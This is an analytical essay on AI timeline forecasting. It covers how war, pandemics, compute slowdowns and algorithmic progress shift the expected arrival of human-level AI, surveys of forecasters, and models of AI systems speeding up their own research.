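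The value of being first is also uncertain. Amodei estimates that the US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If followers always catch up that quickly, a company that delays briefly loses some sales but little else. Being first is worth much more if the leader can use human-level AI to pull far ahead before anyone catches up. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive military advantage this way, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to attack or threaten it first. Belief in a fast takeoff therefore makes both a race and a war more likely.

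So far, competition has affected the pace of AI development much more than reluctance has. The large technology companies kept raising their investment steeply in 2026, while the pauses delayed work by only weeks. Still, the pauses show that companies will stop briefly without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop for six months while a competitor moved ahead.

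### War, pandemics and depression

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an essay contest on the future of AI. They estimate the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. The term means AI that does nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, with enough chips and robots to do it at scale. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Probability |
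|---|---|
| Somebody invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI systems don't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
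| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |
| All ten together | 0.4% |

The seventh condition covers cases where early AGI systems warn people to slow down or take action themselves. The paper gives a 38 per cent probability that the last five conditions all hold, and so a 62 per cent chance that politics or disaster delays transformative AGI past 2043.

War is the largest disaster risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40 per cent chance of severe war in the period, and a 75 per cent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the end of the period. Most of the 40 per cent comes from the risk of war over Taiwan. Its chip factories depend on imported materials, spare parts and software, so they could stop even if China took the island without a fight. Either side might also sabotage them. Other factories would need years to take over the work. Existing chips elsewhere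 would keep running, though, and researchers could go on improving algorithms.

The probability of a war over Taiwan is little more than an educated guess. In July 2021 six experienced forecasters gave a median chance of 14 per cent that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. At a constant rate, that implies a 36 per cent chance over 15 years. No such conflict occurred in those five years, but this is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy because a 14 per cent chance already made that outcome likely. The paper also derives a 71 per cent figure from surveys in which about 8 per cent of experts expected a conflict within a year. That figure deserves little weight, because the share of experts who expect an event is not its probability.

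War can also speed up technology. Governments paid for some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War, and a government at war today might spend much more on military AI. The extra money would speed up progress less if the war also cut off the supply of chips.

The paper bases its estimate for pandemics on research that implies a 1 per cent annual risk of one like the Spanish flu, or 18 per cent over 20 years. It estimates only a 5 per cent chance of a decisive delay, because many such pandemics would be too short or come too late to matter. Engineered pandemics add another 5 per cent. They are rarer, but better AI and biotechnology make them easier to cause.

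The estimated chance of a depression like that of the 1930s is 10 per cent over 20 years, assuming it was the only one in about 200 years. Perhaps half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. Research suffered in the 1930s, when US patent applications fell by more than 40 per cent and did not recover until the 1960s.

This probably understates the financial risk, since AI investment could collapse without a general depression. Világgazdaság reports that companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. Over three months, the extra interest investors demand for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for the data-centre company CoreWeave and by 1.78 points for Oracle. Lenders already distinguish companies with steady income from those that depend on outside money.

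### Multiplying ten estimates

The arithmetic behind the 0.4 per cent is valid. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. But people easily underestimate the probabilities of the later steps, because they don't fully imagine a world where the earlier ones have already happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50 per cent chance at each, Trump's chance of being nominated was about 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone expected, and his chance at the sixth is better than even.

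Small errors of this kind multiply across the ten estimates, which have a geometric mean of about 58 per cent. Ten steps at 75 per cent each would give an overall probability of 5.6 per cent, and ten at 90 per cent would give 35 per cent. The paper tries to allow for connections between the steps. For example, it assumes that a world close to AGI builds chip factories much faster but also faces more regulation and a greater risk of war. It is hard to tell whether these adjustments are large enough, since nobody has observed such a world.

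Most of the pessimism comes from the technical conditions. Even with no risk from politics or disasters, the result would be only 1.1 per cent. The lowest estimate, 16 per cent for cost, assumes that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, 100,000 times the figure Hutter cites. If Hutter's figure is closer to what AI needs, one to ten H100 chips would match a brain, and 16 per cent is much too low.

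The result also depends on the definition of human-level AI. Such AI could exist before it was cheap, had robot bodies or ran on enough chips to replace most workers. Dropping those three conditions raises the result from 0.4 to 9 per cent, with every other estimate unchanged.

The probabilities for disasters also depend on how soon AGI would otherwise arrive. A 40 per cent chance of severe war over 20 years is about 2.5 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over four years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, and advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the disaster estimates substantially. Their paper also counts only delays that last beyond 2043. If AGI would otherwise come in 2030, an eight-year delay from war would be a huge speed bump, but it wouldn't change the answer to the contest's question.

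## How far a change in each input moves the expected date

A chip shortage, a better algorithm and a six-week pause all affect when human-level AI arrives, and the easiest way to compare them is by how many years each moves the date. This requires a fixed target, such as an amount of effective compute, although nobody knows how much human-level AI needs.

### A worked example

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, both close to recent estimates. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. If human-level AI needs a million times today's effective compute, the wait is

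years = log(gap) / log(growth of compute × growth of efficiency)

which gives log(1,000,000) / log(13.5) = 5.3 years. If growth in compute falls to twofold a year, effective compute grows only sixfold and the wait rises to 7.7 years. If compute stops growing, it is 12.6 years. If compute keeps growing and algorithms stop improving, it is 9.2.

One-off losses of chips delay the expected date much less. If half of all chips disappeared tomorrow and growth then resumed at the old rate, human-level AI would arrive about three months late. Losing nine-tenths of them would delay it by less than 11 months. Underestimating the gap by a factor of ten would also add just under 11 months at full speed.

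METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), makes the same point about its own forecasts. OpenAI's o1 had a 50 per cent horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At one doubling every 218 days, that takes 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon was half as long, the date is seven months later, but if horizons double every four months, the wait falls to 2.7 years.

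The example assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. That is probably false, because researchers need compute to test ideas and some algorithms help mainly in large runs. The opposite extreme is to assume that growth in efficiency is strictly proportional to growth in compute. Under that assumption, the rates above give 0.73 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of compute, and the results change a lot.

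| Growth of compute per year | Years if efficiency always triples | Years if efficiency follows compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| None | 12.6 | in effect never |

In the last case efficiency would keep improving for a while. But if each doubling took twice as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of ideas getting harder to find, closing the gap would take about 900,000 years. Only a large increase in research labour, perhaps from AI systems, could prevent this delay.

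Multiplying compute by efficiency also gives misleading results for a sudden cut. A company that loses nine-tenths of its chips still has the models it has trained, so dividing its effective compute by ten exaggerates the loss. But it can apply new algorithms only at a tenth of the old rate, so keeping its past training compute in the formula and letting efficiency grow understates the loss. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post that uses the AI Futures Project's model, avoids both errors by tracking how much training the company does each year. In that model, getting from one milestone to the next takes about six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The comparison holds compute fixed in both cases from the time of the cut.

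In this model the slowdown works out to

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where k is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If k is 4 and β is 1, N is about 6.3. The value of k comes partly from a poll of AI researchers, so the sixfold figure is less solid than the formula suggests.

### The compute-slowdown forecast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens to METR's time horizons if algorithms depend entirely on compute. They assume that the horizon Y is some function of effective compute, Y = F(A × C), where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Efficiency follows the earlier equation for ideas getting harder to find, with experimental compute in place of research effort. After a while, it grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, where λ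 measures how strongly that compute raises the rate of discovery. If experimental and training compute grow together, then

growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where e is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute with the same algorithms. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that e was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

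The test used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the slope was similar in both families. The estimate of e is 0.454, so ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. The same calculation implies that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining, though the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 37. The paper doesn't treat two families as decisive evidence, and the line flattens slightly at the top.

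Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A slowdown around then is also plausible for physical reasons, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the largest investments will have to wait four to five years for new chip factories. Whitfill and colleagues find that a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

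Adding human researchers to the equation hardly changes the result, and halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent. Allowing for the flattening delays a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success by seven years instead of two. The model leaves out AI systems that do research and, according to the paper, would stop being accurate if those systems made progress accelerate on existing hardware.

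The baseline has already proved too slow. With a doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon in February 2025 should have grown to a little over four hours by May 2026. By then the best model had reached at least 16 hours, the most METR can reliably measure, which is about 13 months ahead of the trend. Compute can't easily explain this, since growth in chip supply had slowed and training compute had barely grown. Reinforcement learning and AI's help with research are more plausible explanations, and the forecasting model has no term for either.

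The predicted delay hasn't been tested, because the slowdown isn't expected until about 2028. That may be too late to affect some milestones. If horizons keep doubling every four months from 16 hours, they will reach a working month of about 167 hours in the middle of 2027. A slowdown a year later couldn't delay that, but it could add years to later milestones.

### Half as much of each input

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked researchers how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving research effort or algorithmic progress least. They placed funding and work on training data in between.

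All five inputs mattered substantially, and Grace and colleagues see the fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. This evidence is weak because opinions on each input varied widely, and suspiciously many people answered that halving an input would have made no difference or wiped out all progress, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

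The inputs are also hard to compare because halving research effort lowers a level, while halving the fall in computing costs slows a rate of change. In the worked example, lowering a level adds months to the wait and slowing a rate adds years. This difference can't fully explain the survey's ranking, since algorithmic progress is also a rate and still ranked low. Halving the number of compute doublings per year adds 2.2 years in the example, and halving the number of efficiency doublings adds 1.4, so their order in the survey is what one would expect.

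In an older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2 per cent of participants said that unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress. The rest, who expected less than a doubling, must have thought that something else, such as ideas or skilled people, would soon limit progress.

### How forecasters changed their dates

AI Impacts has also asked researchers in four surveys when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It fell to 2042 in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited responded, and staff of the leading laboratories are probably under-represented because they now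 publish less. The form of the question moves the expected date as much as several years of news. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year with a 50 per cent chance gave a median wait of 17 years, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

The AI Futures Project's revisions are easier to trace to an input, because its model makes its inputs explicit. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* moved the expected date for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new central dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The group's own explanation for the delay deserves more weight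 than 一色's, which is a shortage of power, data centres and chips.

By August 2026 the dates had moved slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become dissatisfied with time horizons as a guide, because it is unclear what horizon would mean full automation of coding. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

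In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had previously given a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The new estimate of AI's contribution to research therefore moved his date by more than a year.

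One company's data is limited evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below half, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

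Forecasts from larger groups are later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, thought in April and May 2026. The median forecasts are earlier for two long-running questions about general AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that the expected wait on such questions has fallen from 50 years to five, even when the milestone includes robotics. The writer Scott Alexander gives his own dates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

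| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes set tests of language, mathematics and a video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and can assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
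| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | None |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
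| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Same | 2050 | Same |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | None |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the milestones. An AI that replaces AI researchers might still be a poor lawyer or teacher, so the first date should be earlier than the 2050 one even if everybody agreed about the technology. But the two AI Impacts rows show that these differences explain little of the spread, because their dates are 56 years apart even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

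### From 2028 to 2050

In a 2023 comparison, changing some of a model's inputs moved its median date by up to 29 years. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines projections of algorithmic progress, investment and hardware to estimate when developers will have enough compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. With Epoch AI's own inputs, the median was 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of those inputs with forecasts from a tournament, and the median became 2052 with the experts' forecasts and 2065 with the superforecasters'. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75 per cent. They evidently doubted that the amount of compute assumed in the model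 would be enough.

The worked example can give either 2028 or 2050 under assumptions that people hold. The table below counts from the start of 2027. In its last column, compute grows only 1.7-fold a year, roughly the growth that the large technology companies could fund from their own rising cash flow, and efficiency follows compute.

| Gap in effective compute | AI doubles the present pace | Present pace continues | Compute slows and efficiency follows |
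|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 |
| A millionfold | 2029 | 2032 | 2042 |
| A billionfold | 2030 | 2034 | 2049 |

The expected date is near 2050 only if the gap is large and growth is slow, since either one alone gives 2034. It is 2028 only if the gap is small and AI helps. Alexander lists similar uncertainties. His 2034 median would be too late if AI speeds up its own improvement. It would be too early if a compute bottleneck around 2028 also slows algorithmic progress, or if AI can't learn continually, which would amount to a gap that more compute alone can't close.

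Recent growth is evidence against the slowest column, at least for benchmarks. In April 2026 the best 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every seven months. But the same forecast reached eight hours only by 2030, which implies that the next doubling or so would take three years. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028. By Naam's figures, an extrapolation from the ECI gives OpenAI's models almost nine hours in the autumn of 2026, so the experts' date looks much too late.

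But the 2050 forecast concerns whole occupations, and Naam's 16-minute horizon for real work at OpenAI would have to double just over nine times to reach a working month. It would get there in late 2029 if it doubled every four months, and in early 2036 if it doubled every year. Naam's data cover too short a period to choose between those dates.

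## AI systems that do AI research

Most forecasts of human-level AI within the next two years assume that AI will speed up its own development. A laboratory with a better model can use it to write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms, and those algorithms lead to an even better model. Hardly anyone disputes that this already happens to some degree, but people disagree about whether each round of improvement will make the next one come sooner.

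### The feedback loop

One round has three steps:

1. A better model adds research effort, because it takes over more of the researchers' work or does it faster.
2. The extra effort produces better algorithms, data and code.
3. These yield a better model from the same training compute, or let more copies of a model run on the same chips.

AI can also help design chips, but Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a laboratory can use a new model almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Older technologies have similar feedback loops. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. AI research would be different if models did so much of the work that each advance sped up nearly the whole process.

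The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His conclusion requires a further assumption about how quickly improvements get harder. If a machine is twice as good at research but the next improvement takes three times as much work, progress would slow down.

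Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had popularised the idea of self-improving AI, centred *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) on the question of what return a mind gets when it uses its thinking to become better at thinking. He compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly fewer than one other to split on average, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that returns need not fall quickly, since a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has achieved far more than four times as much. He had no measurements from AI research, which later work has tried to supply.

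### Returns to research effort

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the question with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

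| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress stays exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up and becomes infinite after 8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. But the number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up whenever the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

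The returns to research effort, r, summarise this in one number. It is the number of doublings of efficiency that researchers get from one doubling of their cumulative effort. The rows of the table correspond to r of about 0.6, exactly 1 and about 1.7. If twice as many researchers work twice as fast, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is more than 1 when r is below 1, and less than 1 when r is above 1.

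Suppose AI has taken over all AI research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 30 days. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in ten months. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway progress but not a very fast first year.

That first year depends heavily on how much research AI can do at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10^13 tokens a day. On a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens during tasks of up to eight hours, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. A leading laboratory employs a few thousand people.

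This assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher needs no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would shorten the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two.

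Software on a fixed set of chips must have some physical limit to its efficiency, so r can't stay above 1 forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching effective limits. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at its estimate of the recent growth rate of effective compute, which is tenfold a year. Nobody has measured the limit, but it would be a strange coincidence if it were just above human level.

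### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought lists several such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
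| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| AI chips | about 5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these software fields, and plausible estimates for it range from 0.8 to 2.4. The figures leave out much of what laboratories gain after pretraining, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Including these, Forethought's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more compute every year, while a software-driven explosion would have to run on existing hardware. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range.

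Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90 per cent interval, about 1.1 to 3.2, is the only one that lies entirely above 1. The widest interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

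A count of language papers misses a lot of the research that language models rely on, such as the computer vision work that produced "residual connections", which are shortcuts between layers. If research in other fields and at universities grew more slowly than the work being counted, the true r would be higher. On the other hand, many published papers contribute nothing to the leading models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI's own inputs. In natural logarithms, its compute grew by about 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. Compute took about two-thirds of the research budget, so

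r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is too close to 1 for us to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down. Ho and Whitfill add that, in a simple model where compute for experiments stops growing, all their estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

They also question whether the equation applies at all. Economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research could increase that number by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress within minutes. It also treats smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers, although any number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little.

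So the published values of r are weak evidence. Most of the central estimates for AI are above 1 before any correction for compute, which makes the possibility of accelerating progress hard to dismiss, but they don't justify a confident prediction of it.

### Tenfold faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to work out how quickly progress could speed up. They start from the earlier equation for ideas getting harder to find,

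dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the quality of AI software, E the research effort, λ the response of discovery to effort, and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. Once AI does all the research, they assume that effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

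Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality therefore raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and all nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

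The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- AI does all AI research from the first day.
- Doubling software quality has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. This is reasonable if the improvement makes models cheaper to run, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable if it makes them more capable instead.
- Compute and data don't hold research back.
- λ and β keep their historical values while efficiency improves about 500-fold.

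The value of λ looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would speed up discovery 2.6-fold, but some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds with this change, but it wouldn't if r were below 1.

Starting from today's pace biases the estimate in the other direction, because millions of AI researchers would presumably make the first doubling faster. If the first doubling took one month, all nine would take less than four months. The year and a half begins only once AI does all AI research, which Chan and colleagues think might happen within a few years, though they don't predict a date.

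Some past software gains depended on growing compute, so the historical estimates of r are probably too high for a fixed stock of chips. The estimates also mostly ignore progress after pretraining, which would make them too low. Nobody knows which error is larger.

### Whether progress already sustains itself

AI does only part of AI research today, so r alone can't show how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this requires

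return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, as in the economic loop, and r is the return to research. If AI does all the research and research effort doubles when efficiency doubles, the other two terms multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate how strongly capability responds to efficiency from how ECI scores rise with training compute. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points, so doubling it adds 4.5. At that rate, the 13.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute from the earlier example would add 17 points a year, fairly close to the 14 to 16 that Epoch AI and OpenAI find.

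The remaining term is the response of research effort to capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each extra ECI point must add about 15 per cent to research effort to make up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

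The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15 per cent a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

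Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain. Research also needs compute, so faster engineers don't raise its output in proportion. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's November 2026 estimates imply AI alone has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that speedup came with a normal year's gain of 15 points, it would be less than 4 per cent a point.

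The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to 8 per cent a point if the return to research is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and the staff's fourfold gain would then exceed it. It falls to about 7 per cent if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs only triple. It rises if a shortage of compute pushes the return below 1.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the recent gain would be 15 per cent a point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Progress had probably not become self-sustaining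 by the summer of 2026, but the margin is too uncertain to say how long that will last.

Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI agents. Laboratories would get an even better measure by giving a newer model to randomly chosen teams and comparing how much research teams complete with and without it.

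### How much research AI does now

Almost all available figures come from the companies themselves or from people estimating their own productivity. Cunningham et al. and Chan et al. report the following.

| Measure | Result | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of technical workers using AI, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as high | The workers, in a METR survey |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using Claude, April 2026 | about 4 times as high | The staff, in an Anthropic survey |
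| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research work done by AI with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used by its coding agents | 100 times as high after six months, July 2026 | OpenAI |

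People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced programmers were doing in their own projects. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust productivity surveys that aren't checked against an objective measure.

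Counts of code don't have that problem, but they measure the wrong thing, because an agent can write ten lines where a careful engineer would write three, and much of an AI researcher's work is deciding what to test. OpenAI's growing use of compute for coding agents is somewhat better evidence, because chips are scarce and a chip that is running an agent can't be used for experiments. But if the agents' share of compute was tiny to begin with, it may still be small after a 100-fold rise.

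Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent comes closest to measuring automation directly. It is the share of work that Claude leads while people supervise at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may well misjudge how much a person contributed. The share rose from 1 per cent in five months, which is a large enough increase that some of it is probably real, but the exact figure is unreliable. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the research became, since companies tend to automate the easiest work first.

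OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be useful, but OpenAI's researchers remain heavily involved in the work.

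These gains should eventually show up in the overall pace of progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had doubled from all causes, of which AI is only one. The low end of METR's range is a factor of 1.3, so the true speed-up could be much smaller.

Outsiders have run few tests of AI agents on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the result fits METR's finding that judgment lags behind technical skill.

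METR has also tested how much more progress agents make with a larger budget. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each 1 per cent gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human work. Agents found the first gains more cheaply but hardly improved after the first few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run. If other tasks show the same pattern, running more copies of an AI system adds much less research effort than it does in the models of full automation.

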